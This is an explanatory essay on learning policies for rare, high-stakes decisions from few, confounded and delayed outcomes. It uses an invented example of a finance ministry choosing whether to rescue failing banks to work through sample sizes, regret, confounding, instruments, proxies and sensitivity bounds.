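# Learning policies for unique high-stakes decisions from sparse, confounded and delayed outcomes

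## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Policy learning uses past decisions and their outcomes to work out a rule for future decisions. It works best when the same decision recurs thousands of times and each result arrives soon. But a government may face the collapse of a large bank only once in a generation, and a company may settle its long-term strategy just as rarely. Mistakes in these decisions do serious harm, decision-makers often act on reasons they never write down, and years pass before anyone can judge the result. The question is whether the outcomes of earlier decisions are enough to learn a good policy for such decisions.

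### A ministry with thirty cases

In an invented example, a finance ministry must decide whether to rescue a failing bank. Its staff have collected 30 roughly comparable cases. In some, the government rescued the bank, and in others it let the bank fail. The staff count a case as a success if no wider crisis follows within five years.

A real ministry would probably struggle to find many more. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 systemic banking crises in the whole world between 1970 and 2025, borderline ones included. That is about three a year. Only five countries had more than two. (These are crises of entire banking systems rather than failures of single banks, so the count is only a rough guide to how fast the ministry's kind of evidence accumulates.)

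A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "rescue the bank if it holds more than a tenth of the country's deposits, otherwise let it fail". As Rawat explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), this is the term's meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses a score to improve its decisions. A finance ministry would normally call the rescue itself a policy.

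A *history* records the situations, actions and outcome of one case from start to end. The shortest history of a failing bank has one situation, one action and one outcome, but real ones have more situations and actions. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss National Bank supplied 168 billion francs of emergency liquidity, and UBS then took over the bank, backed by a state guarantee of 9 billion francs.

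*Past practice* is the policy that produced the recorded decisions. Usually nobody wrote it down. The technical literature calls it the behaviour policy, and it calls the new rule that the ministry is considering the target policy; *candidate policy* is a plainer name for the latter. What the ministry wants to know about a candidate policy is its *policy value*, the average outcome that would follow if every ministry in the population of cases applied it. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

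$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(A)], \qquad A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the situation, $A$ is the action the candidate policy $\pi$ picks in that situation, and $Y(a)$ is the outcome that would follow action $a$. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a policy value of 0.7 means that 70 cases in 100 would succeed. But for each bank, the record contains $Y(a)$ for only one of the two actions.

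*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a candidate policy from histories produced by past practice. *Offline reinforcement learning* means using the same fixed record to search for the best policy, without collecting new data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues preferred this name to the older "batch reinforcement learning" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They point out that an algorithm may have no way to discover how to get a very good result if the record contains no examples of one, and that a policy can beat past practice only by departing from it. Every claimed improvement is therefore a claim about what would have happened under a course of action other than the recorded one.

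To answer such a question from the record, the ministry needs *overlap*, which means that past practice must sometimes have included the actions that the candidate policy would take in the same situations. Formally, $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ whenever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$, where $\mu$ is past practice. If every government in the 30 cases rescued its largest bank, the record contains no evidence on what happens when a government lets its largest bank fail. A single exception would satisfy the formal condition, but the estimate would depend on that one bank, so Rawat adds a practical requirement that the probability not be too small.

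A *confounder* is a factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes one, the severity of illness, in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may give fluids earlier to the sickest patients, who do worse, so a careless analyst will conclude that early fluids do harm. If the record includes severity, the analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. A confounder is *hidden* if the record does not contain it. For example, bank supervisors might know privately which failing banks are basically sound, and ministries might rescue mainly those. Rescues would then look effective even if they achieved nothing.

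The last term is *identification*. An answer is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Rawat describes identification as a logical property, not a statistical one. If two explanations predict exactly the same records, no number of records can distinguish them. For example, records that omit the supervisors' private opinions may not distinguish "rescues prevent crises" from "ministries rescue the banks that would not have caused a crisis anyway".

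### Four difficulties

The ministry's trouble has four sources, and more cases would cure only some of them.

With only 30 outcomes, success rates among rescued and abandoned banks will vary by chance. This variation is noise, and more cases reduce it, though slowly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys guarantees that a learned policy will, with high probability, come within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Nearly all the required sample sizes grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. They also grow with the number of successive decisions. A record can provide much less information than its size suggests, which is a particular concern with only 30 banks. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, the estimate was only as reliable as one from a few dozen, because so few doctors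 had done what the policy would have done.

Confounding produces bias, an error in one direction that more cases of the same kind do not reduce. Rawat gives an artificial example with a known exact answer. A firm decides in each period whether to keep or replace an engine, and an unrecorded grade affects both the firm's choice and the engine's wear. Under one grade, the firm keeps a low-mileage engine 25% of the time, and a kept engine degrades with probability 0.3. Under the other, the figures are 75% and 0.7. The grades are equally common, so if the firm always kept such engines, half of them would degrade. Among the engines it actually kept, 60% degrade because the bad grade is over-represented. An analyst who treats 60% as the true degradation rate estimates the value of a sensible replacement policy as 4.74, when the true value is 5.34.

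That is an error of about −0.60, even with infinite data. Rawat then ran twenty simulations of 2,000 forty-period histories each, and the average error was again −0.60. Adding the grade to the record reduced the error to 0.01, whereas adding more histories without it would not have helped. A hidden confounder is therefore a failure of identification, which is a separate problem from poor overlap. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends caution about actions that the record covers badly to address poor overlap, and causal adjustment for the reasons behind the decisions to address confounding.

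The rules for including cases in a record can also introduce bias. Laeven and Valencia define a banking crisis partly by how much the government intervened; unless losses are very severe, an episode needs at least three of six types of large intervention. In March 2023 customers withdrew 42 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. The American authorities protected all its depositors, the runs did not spread, and the episode does not count as a systemic crisis. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets, but its rescue is also excluded because the central bank's support was 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, below the 5% threshold, and nothing was spent on restructuring. These rules are reasonable for a history of crises, but a ministry that drew its 30 cases from the list would miss some of the rescues that worked best, and a longer list built by the same rules would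 also omit them.

Delay slows the correction of bad policies and complicates *credit assignment*, the task of working out which of many actions caused the final outcome. Under the five-year rule, the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors has no outcome until March 2028, and a ministry that adopts a bad policy today will need at least five years to notice. In that time a government may lend, guarantee, nationalise and rewrite its capital rules, while the central bank moves interest rates for its own reasons. These problems are mostly a shortage of data, since time supplies the missing outcomes and enough varied histories would separate the effects of the actions. But if governments always combine a guarantee with a loan, the problem becomes a failure of identification, because no number of histories would be enough to isolate the guarantee's effect.

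A *unique decision* has no past case close enough to count as a repetition of it, so it is doubtful whether the past cases apply at all. The bank runs of 2023 were faster than any before them, which Laeven and Valencia attribute partly to concentrated deposits and easy online withdrawals, and a ministry may reasonably wonder what it can learn from a run in 1985. The causes of crises also change. Most of the crises added in Laeven and Valencia's latest update began with shocks outside finance, such as the fall in oil prices from late 2014, whereas the 2007–09 crisis began within it. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may fail at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. A thousand more old cases would let the ministry estimate more precisely what worked in the old conditions. But applying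 that estimate to new conditions requires a reason to believe that the relevant causes are the same, which the old cases alone cannot provide, so uniqueness is also a failure of identification.

### A good policy and the right decision

Even if the ministry overcame all of this and learned the best policy exactly, it still would not know whether rescuing this particular bank is right.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is a question about doing. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about imagining, because it takes what happened as given and asks about an alternative. Policy value is at the level of doing. Whether a crisis would have come if the ministry had not rescued this bank is a question about imagining.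 Rawat notes that answering it requires a fully specified causal model of how each outcome comes about.

Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 banks of a certain type, 60 would fail without a wider crisis if the ministry left them all alone, and 70 would avoid one if it rescued them all. Rescuing all of them is then a better policy than rescuing none. These figures are consistent with rescue preventing 10 crises and causing none, but equally with it preventing 40 and causing 30 others, perhaps through the public debt it creates. Even a perfect randomised experiment could not distinguish the two cases, because no ministry can both rescue a bank and let it fail. In the second case, the ministry should have left 30 of the banks alone, but it may have no way of knowing which.

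Neither a crisis after a rescue nor five quiet years therefore shows whether the policy was good. If the ministry describes its own bank in more detail to find closer matches, fewer of the 30 cases match, and a full enough description leaves none. A ministry that will decide only once still has good reason to follow the policy with the best average outcome, given what it knows, but it cannot count on later cases to even out its luck.

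### Tasks that allow another try

Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning come from tasks that a program can repeat at will. AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games of Go against itself. A system that writes software can run its code against a set of tests and try again after each failure, millions of times if the computing budget allows. Rawat uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for this situation, in which the researcher owns the process that generates the data and can produce new histories at almost no cost. Outcomes are then plentiful and quick. There is also no hidden confounding, because the program picks its own actions and no unrecorded human reasons influence them.

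Live deployments have a similar profile. In the cases that Rawat collects, the ride-hailing company DiDi assigns drivers to orders every two seconds, and an advertising system at Meta learned from more than a billion logged steps. Gains over the existing methods were typically one or two per cent. None of the deployments involves macroeconomic policy, which Rawat explains by saying that policymakers cannot cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions, often cannot randomise them, and lack dense and fast feedback. These cases are decent evidence about where the method has worked so far, mostly at a handful of very large technology firms, but weaker evidence about what a careful analyst could learn from 30 bank failures.

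### Two answers

One view is that the ministry can't learn a policy from data like these. Rawat comes close to saying this in a list of warning signs for firms, writing that rare, one-shot or low-volume decisions "leave nothing to learn from". On this view, the ministry should rely on judgement and distrust anyone who claims to have derived a policy from the record.

The other answer is that learning from such data is possible but depends on assumptions and on knowledge from elsewhere. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that more data, memory and computation would not eventually solve every decision problem. They conclude that the analyst must combine the data with knowledge of the causes at work, and that doing so can sometimes answer questions about actions that nobody has taken. Where that knowledge is too weak to determine a single value, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* recommends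 reporting the range of values consistent with the data, which may be enough to rule out a bad policy.

Both sides could accept Steier's claim that consistent improvement is impossible "without further assumptions" when the record does not cover the situations to which a good policy would lead. They disagree about whether a ministry can find assumptions strong enough to substitute for the missing cases, and whether it can check those assumptions before relying on them.

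## Counting how much past outcomes can reveal

The ministry should start by counting its cases and working out what it could learn from that many under ideal conditions. These conditions are that each history contains a single decision, that governments chose between rescue and failure as if by coin toss, and that the cases are independent. Real records fall short on all three. For example, histories with many steps quickly lose usable evidence, and bank failures tend to cluster. If 30 cases are too few even under ideal conditions, they will be too few in practice.

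Suppose the true success rate is 60% with rescue and 50% without. The ministry does not know these rates, but it has 15 cases with rescue and 15 without.

### Detecting a gap of ten points

The conventional approach is to ask whether the difference in the record is *statistically significant*. At the usual 5% level, this means that a difference so large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two options were equally good. *Power* is the probability of getting a significant result when a real gap exists, and researchers typically aim for 80%. A standard approximation for the number of cases needed per option is

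$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, give a lower figure of 309 for a ten-point gap, mainly because they test for a difference in one direction only.

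With 15 cases per option, the 95% margin of error on the difference is $1.96\sqrt{0.49/15}$, or about 35 percentage points. Even if the observed gap equaled the true gap of ten points, the 95% confidence interval would range from rescue being 25 points worse to 45 points better. The chance of a statistically significant result is about 8%.

Another way to see the problem is to measure the evidence in a single outcome. Take only the rescued banks, and ask whether their success rate is 60% or 50%. A success is 1.2 times as likely under the first rate as under the second, which is worth $\log_2 1.2 = 0.26$ bits of evidence for 60%. A failure is only 0.8 times as likely, which is worth 0.32 bits against. If the true rate is 60%, the average is

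$$D = 0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.158 - 0.129 = 0.029 \text{ bits}.$$

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 0.03 bits barely changes them. Fifteen outcomes supply about 0.44 bits on average, enough to turn even odds into roughly 1.35 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take around 150 outcomes.

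Large gaps are much easier to detect. If the two rates were 80% and 20%, each outcome would supply 1.2 bits, about 40 times as much. The formula above then gives 7 cases per option and a more cautious version gives 10, though both figures are rough at such small numbers. So 30 cases could well be enough to show that one option is vastly better, but they are far too few to establish a ten-point advantage.

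### Choosing well without significance

The ministry must still decide what to do about its bank, and a non-significant result doesn't show which option is better. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) argues that significance tests are a poor way to choose between treatments. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment but a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, and he finds nothing in the theory of testing to justify the difference. The tests also don't account for the size of the loss from each mistake. He prefers to judge a rule by its *regret*. In a choice between two options, this is the probability of picking the worse one multiplied by the loss from doing so.

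The simplest rule is to pick the option with the better record. With 15 cases of each option, the standard error of the difference is 18 points, so the true gap of ten points is 0.55 standard errors. By the normal approximation, the ministry picks the better option 71% of the time. Its expected loss is $0.29 \times 10$, or about 3 points, compared with 5 for a coin toss.

A ministry that lets banks fail unless rescue has a significantly better record would make the wrong choice 92% of the time and lose about 9 points on average, which is much worse than tossing a coin. It would do very well if letting banks fail were the better option, but it needs some independent reason to think so.

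No ministry knows the true gap between two options' success rates in advance, so Manski and Tetenov computed the worst average loss over all possible pairs of rates. They compared picking the option with the better record with adopting the new option only if a one-sided test showed it was significantly better.

| Worst average loss allowed | Cases per option, picking the better record | Cases per option, 5% test |
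|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 145 | 3,488 |
| 3 points | 17 | 382 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 |
| 10 points | 2 | 33 |
| 15 points | 1 | 16 |

The case numbers in the first column are small because the two parts of regret, the chance of a wrong choice and the loss from it, offset each other. When the gap is tiny, the ministry will often choose wrongly but lose little, and when the gap is large, it will rarely choose wrongly. The test does badly at gaps in between. According to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), the test's worst average loss with 145 cases per option is 5 points. This occurs at a true gap of about 8 points, where the test leads to the wrong choice about 60% of the time.

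Some medical trials already use this logic. In an example from *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials*, 19 patients per group provide an 80% chance of selecting the better of two treatments with response rates of 20% and 10%. Detecting the same gap with the power formula would take nearly 200 per group. Manski describes a larger trial that assigned 1,939 melanoma patients to either lymph node surgery or observation. The investigators considered a 5-point difference in survival meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which amounts to accepting an average loss of 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the average loss that low, even after counting a common side effect of the surgery.

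An example from early 2020 is closer to the ministry's position. Doctors in China gave 99 patients with severe COVID-19 two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir, on top of standard care, while 100 others received standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19 of the treated patients and 25 of the others had died. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit. Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have taken the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs, because there was no proven standard treatment to defer to. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. This doesn't refute Manski, since a choice can be reasonable on the evidence available and still turn out wrong, but it is a reminder that a ministry that follows the better record will often be wrong.

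Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022) argue in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* that judging a rule by its average loss can make choices too sensitive to chance variation in the data, since one extra success may switch the whole population from one treatment to the other. They propose penalising large losses more than proportionately, for example by squaring them, which leads to splitting the population between treatments according to the strength of the evidence. A ministry with one failing bank can't divide it between treatments, although it may be able to choose a partial measure. The 71% figure assumes that the ministry had no prior reason to favour either option. If it had good reasons, half a bit of evidence should not overturn them.

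### The cost of tailoring

So far the ministry has compared rescuing every bank with rescuing none, but a useful policy would distinguish between banks. Suppose the ministry sorts banks into 20 types by traits such as size and funding, and considers three options for each type: rescue, a forced sale, or failure. To estimate all 60 combinations separately and detect ten-point gaps within each type, it would need about $60 \times 385 = 23{,}100$ cases. At the historical rate of about three systemic crises a year, collecting them would take 7,700 years.

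Choosing well again takes fewer cases than proving a difference. With two options instead of three, limiting the worst average loss to 3 points within each of the 20 types would take 17 cases of each option per type, or 680 in total. That is still four times the number of systemic crises since 1970.

The ministry can reduce these numbers by assuming that different types of bank have something in common. For example, it might assume that the gap between any two options is the same for every type, even though some types do worse overall. Every case then provides evidence about the same few gaps, and about 385 cases per option, or 1,155 in total, would be enough if each type had a similar mix of options. Using evidence from similar cases in this way matters even more when no close precedent exists. Steier surveys guarantees that show the same pattern. If the analyst treats every situation separately,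 the data required grows with the number of situations times the number of options. If outcomes depend linearly on a few known features, it grows with the number of features instead. In one of these results it grows with the cube of that number, so the list of features needs to be short.

If the assumption is wrong, the ministry may estimate the average effect precisely and still make bad decisions about individual banks. Suppose rescue adds 30 points to the success rate for half of the types and subtracts 10 for the other half. The average effect is still 10 points, so the ministry will conclude that it should rescue every bank, and more data will make it more confident. Half of its rescues will do harm. Steier warns of "misleading confidence" when analysts apply the linear guarantees to features that don't fit, and recommends testing the fit on data held back from the analysis, but with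 30 cases the ministry can hold back very little.

Statisticians call a difference in effects between groups an *interaction*. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why interactions take so many cases to detect. If half of the cases belong to each group, the estimated difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many cases. For example, if the ministry's rescues had an effect of 12.5 points for large banks and 7.5 for small ones, it would need over 12,000 cases to tell the two effects apart.

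Bigger interactions take fewer cases to detect. The harmful one above, with effects of +30 and −10, would take only about 190 cases in total if the ministry already knew which types to put in which half. So the most damaging interactions are also the easiest to find, though 30 cases are too few even for this one.

Searching for interactions in a small record can also mislead. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size, and the estimates that reach significance exaggerate the true interaction more than threefold on average. If the ministry searches its 30 cases for the kind of bank that benefits most from rescue, it will probably find one, but the true benefit will probably be much smaller than the estimate.

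Researchers have argued for decades about whether to assume that treatments don't interact in factorial trials, which test several treatments at once in different combinations. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reviews the history of this dispute. The statistician Jerzy Neyman thought such trials worked very well when there were no interactions, but that interactions themselves were "practically undetectable". Frank Yates replied that only a factorial trial could assess them at all. According to the review, testing for interactions first and ignoring them if the test finds nothing can produce more false positives than the procedure's nominal error rate suggests.

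*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals. Nineteen had ignored interactions between treatments, and more than half of their results lost significance when the analysis included interactions. Some of those results may still be correct, because including interactions also makes the estimates noisier. But their original significance often depended on assuming that interactions were negligible, and the experiments had too little data to check that.

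### Disasters that have not happened yet

An average success rate can conceal a small chance of something much worse, such as a rescue so expensive that the government itself can no longer borrow. Suppose that none of the ministry's 30 cases ended this way. If the true probability of disaster is $p$, the probability of 30 clean cases in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest $p$ that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit. For $n$ clean cases it is

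$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. Thirty clean cases are therefore compatible with a disaster rate of about 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the ministry would need 300 cases without a single disaster.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

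*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the upper limit as the estimate, out of caution, may backfire in later decisions. For example, suppose one kind of rescue has led to 6 disasters in 300 cases, and a newer kind has led to none in 10. The upper limit for the newer kind is 26%. A ministry that used this figure would choose the older kind, with its 2% disaster rate, only because few governments had tried the newer one.

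The alternative is to start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for what the ministry believed before seeing the cases, and update it. With so little data, the choice of prior matters a lot. After 30 clean cases, two common priors meant to represent ignorance give disaster rates of 3.1% and 1.6%, so the expected cost differs twofold. The ministry would do better to use what it knows about how rescues go wrong, and to state it openly so that others can dispute it.

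### What to write down before going on

The ministry should count the cases for each option separately, because the rarer option limits what it can learn. With 25 rescues and 5 failures instead of 15 of each, the margin of error grows from 35 points to 48, about the same as with 8 cases per option. If the policy will treat some types of bank differently, the ministry needs these counts for each type.

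The ministry should also write down the smallest gap that would matter, preferably before it looks at the outcomes. Medical researchers do this when they plan trials. Manski and Tetenov cite a study of blood-pressure drugs that set the threshold at 15 points and one on preventing infections after minor surgery that set it at 5. They suggest using the same number as the largest average loss a decision-maker will accept. For a choice between two options, the ministry can then read the required number of cases from the table above.

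The last thing to record is the cost of a wrong choice in each direction. Suppose a wider crisis would cost 200 billion. If the two options' success rates differ by ten percentage points, choosing the wrong one costs 20 billion on average, and using the 15-case records instead of a coin toss reduces the expected loss from 10 billion to about 6 billion. If a rescue also costs 10 billion in public money whether or not it works, that offsets 5 points of success, so the ministry should choose rescue only if its recorded success rate is more than 5 points higher.

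## Separating the effect of a decision from the reasons for making it

The sample sizes so far assume that governments chose at random between rescue and failure. In practice governments have reasons for their choices, and if a reason also affects the outcome, comparing success rates can give even the sign of the effect wrongly.

### A record with the wrong sign

Suppose that half of all failing banks are severe cases, with large losses that only the authorities know about, and the other half are mild. Governments rescue 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. A mild case ends without a wider crisis 80% of the time with rescue and 70% without. For a severe case the figures are 40% and 30%. Rescue therefore adds ten points for every bank. A typical 100 cases would look like this:

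| | Rescued | Of which succeeded | Left to fail | Of which succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Mild | 10 | 8 | 40 | 28 |
| All | 50 | 24 (48%) | 50 | 31 (62%) |

An analyst whose record omits severity can use only the bottom row, where rescue looks 14 points worse than failure. Four fifths of the rescued banks were severe cases, compared with one fifth of the others, so the analyst is mostly comparing severe cases with mild ones.

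With a million cases, 240,000 of the 500,000 rescued banks would succeed, as would 310,000 of the 500,000 others. The gap would still be −14 points, but the margin of error would shrink from 35 points with 30 cases to about 0.2, so the analyst would be almost certain of the wrong answer. This is a failure of identification, because the record would be the same if all failing banks were alike, governments chose which to rescue by coin toss, and rescue reduced the success rate from 62% to 48%. A better estimator can't distinguish these two possibilities either. *Doubly robust* estimators combine a model of outcomes with a model of past practice and tolerate errors in one of them, but *Off-policy Policy Evaluation Under Unobserved Confounding* notes that they have the same bias, because neither model includes the hidden factor.

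### Recording the reason

The most direct remedy is to find out how severe each case was, perhaps from minutes or from interviews with the officials involved. The analyst then compares rescued and abandoned banks of the same severity and averages the two differences by how common each kind of bank is:

$$0.5\,(0.8-0.7)+0.5\,(0.4-0.3)=0.10.$$

Weighting gives the same answer. Each rescued bank counts in inverse proportion to its chance of rescue, so a severe case counts $1/0.8=1.25$ times and a mild one $1/0.2=5$ times. The ten mild and 40 severe rescues then represent 50 banks of each kind, and their weighted success rate is 60%, the rate that rescuing every bank would achieve. The same calculation for the abandoned banks gives 50%.

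With 30 cases, adjustment increases the margin of error surprisingly little, from 35 points to about 39. The increase is mainly because only three mild banks were rescued and only three severe ones were not.

The analyst has to assume that no other reason for rescue also affected the outcome, and the record can't confirm this. If the estimate keeps changing as the analyst adjusts for more recorded factors, that is a warning sign, because unrecorded factors might change it further. The analyst should also be wary of adjusting for anything measured after the decision. Losses that emerge a year after a rescue may partly result from the rescue, so adjusting for them could remove some of the effect the ministry wants to measure.

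### Decisions made nearly at random

Chance sometimes partly determines which decision a case receives. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm's predictions could improve on decisions at American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail to await trial. The judges may have seen things in court that the files leave out. Some outcomes are also missing, because a defendant can miss a court date only if a judge released them. *The Selective Labels Problem* is named after these missing outcomes. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because earlier decisions selected them.

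The study could make progress because courts often distribute cases among judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict one releases 80, of whom 14 do. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and treats the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest as if they had been jailed. If seven of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, 11 missed dates remain, three fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so it can't show what would have happened if the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed had been released.

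Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that machine learning could be valuable in bail decisions, and that judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative. But judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so an algorithm that beats them on that outcome may not decide better overall. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty with AI tools in medicine and finance, where the evaluation data come from the decision systems the tools are meant to improve.

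The method assumes that the judges' caseloads are alike. If one judge handles all the weekend arrests, the defendants' recorded traits will probably differ between judges, so comparing those traits can reveal the problem. Banks are a harder case because nobody randomly assigns them to finance ministers. The ministry would need what Rawat calls a natural experiment, an outside event that approximates random assignment. For example, a court might suspend a country's rescue programme for six months. The ministry could then compare banks that failed during the suspension with banks that failed just before it, as long as nobody brought a failure forward to avoid the suspension.

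### Instruments

An *instrument* is something that changes the decision without directly changing the outcome. Suppose that some countries require a parliamentary vote before any rescue, for historical reasons unrelated to their banks, and that this rule reduces the rescue rate from 60% to 40%. With the severity figures above, 56% of cases would succeed in countries without the rule and 54% in countries with it. The rule changes the decision for one bank in five, so the analyst can divide the two-point difference by 0.2 to get the true effect of ten points without knowing anything about severity.

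By the power formula in the previous section, detecting a two-point difference this way would take about 9,700 cases in each group of countries, compared with 385 per option if governments had decided by coin toss.

The analyst must also assume that the voting rule affects crises only through rescues. This assumption fails if banks take fewer risks where they expect less help. One warning sign would be a link between the rule and crises in cases where no government was considering a rescue.

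Another problem, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, is that a yes-or-no instrument usually identifies the effect only for the cases whose treatment it changed. This makes no difference in the example, because rescue helps every bank equally. In general, though, a ministry can't tell in advance whether its own bank is one of those cases, and another instrument would identify the effect for a different group.

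### Proxies for the hidden factor

The ministry may have records that indicate severity imperfectly. Suppose supervisors had issued a warning a year earlier in 70% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. Auditors later discover concealed losses from before the failure in the same proportions of severe and mild cases, and the two signs are unrelated among cases of the same severity. Adjusting for the audit finding as if it were severity improves the estimated effect only slightly, from −14 points to −11.

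Using both signs together gives a much better estimate. Among rescued banks with a warning, auditors found concealed losses in 66%, and 44% succeeded. Among rescued banks without one, both figures were 55%. The success rate therefore falls by one percentage point for each percentage point rise in the share of banks with concealed losses. In the whole population of failing banks, 50% had concealed losses, so extending this linear relationship to 50% gives an estimated success rate of 60% if governments rescued every bank. The same calculation for the abandoned banks gives a success rate of 50% if governments rescued none. The difference of ten points equals the true effect of rescue.

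Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, prove a version of this for long sequences of decisions. One proxy must neither affect the action nor be affected by it, once the analyst accounts for the recorded and hidden factors. The other must not separately influence the outcome, and they use the previous observation and action for this proxy. Together the proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden factors, a condition called *completeness*. They applied the method to a German survey of families, treating time spent with family as the action and suggesting housing, working conditions and education as possible proxies. Working conditions seem a questionable choice, since a demanding job directly reduces the time a person can spend with family.

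In the bank example, the audit finding would be a bad proxy if officials already knew about the concealed losses when they decided, or if auditors examined rescued banks more closely. A weak proxy is easier to detect than either of these problems. If warned and unwarned banks hardly differ in concealed losses, the analyst divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes very unstable. Fifteen rescued banks, about nine with a warning and six without, would be far too few to measure an 11-point difference.

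### Bounding the effect

If none of these remedies is available, the ministry can still ask how wrong its estimate could be. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Jin and colleagues credit to Tan in 2006, limits how strongly hidden factors influenced the decision. Let $e$ be the probability of rescue given everything in the record, and $e(u)$ the probability given the hidden factor $u$ as well. The model assumes that

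$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(u)/(1-e(u))}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Lambda .$$

In words, knowing the hidden factor changes the odds of rescue by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda=1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the severity example, governments rescue half of all banks, so the overall odds of rescue are 1. The odds are 4 for severe cases and 1/4 for mild ones, so the true value of $\Lambda$ is 4.

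The ministry knows that 48% of the rescued banks succeeded, but not what share $q$ of the abandoned banks would have succeeded if governments had rescued them too. Rescuing every bank would have produced a success rate of $0.5\times0.48+0.5\,q$.

The abandoned banks are a different mix of the same kinds of bank. By Bayes' rule, a kind that was less likely to be rescued is more common among them, and the model caps the difference at a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction. The analyst can therefore treat the abandoned banks as a reweighted copy of the rescued ones. Each weight lies between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, and the weights average 1. To make $q$ as high as possible, the analyst gives successes as much weight as the limits allow and failures as little. For an observed success rate $p$, this gives

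$$\max\!\left(\frac{p}{\Lambda},\;1-\Lambda(1-p)\right)\le q\le\min\!\left(\Lambda p,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\Lambda}\right).$$

Take $\Lambda=1.5$. For rescue, $p=0.48$ and $q$ lies between 0.32 and 0.653, so rescuing every bank would succeed between 40% and 56.7% of the time. For failure, $p=0.62$, and the same steps give between 52.5% and 68.3%. The effect of rescue is therefore between $40-68.3=-28$ points and $56.7-52.5=+4$ points. (Jin and colleagues give a closed formula for continuous outcomes. With yes-or-no outcomes like these, the analyst has to impose the condition that the weights average 1 separately.)

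| Λ | Possible chance of rescue, given the hidden factor | Success if every bank is rescued | Success if none is | Effect of rescue, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 62% | −14 |
| 1.5 | 40–60% | 40–57% | 53–68% | −28 to +4 |
| 4 | 20–80% | 30–68% | 39–76% | −46 to +29 |
| No limit | 0–100% | 24–74% | 31–81% | −57 to +43 |

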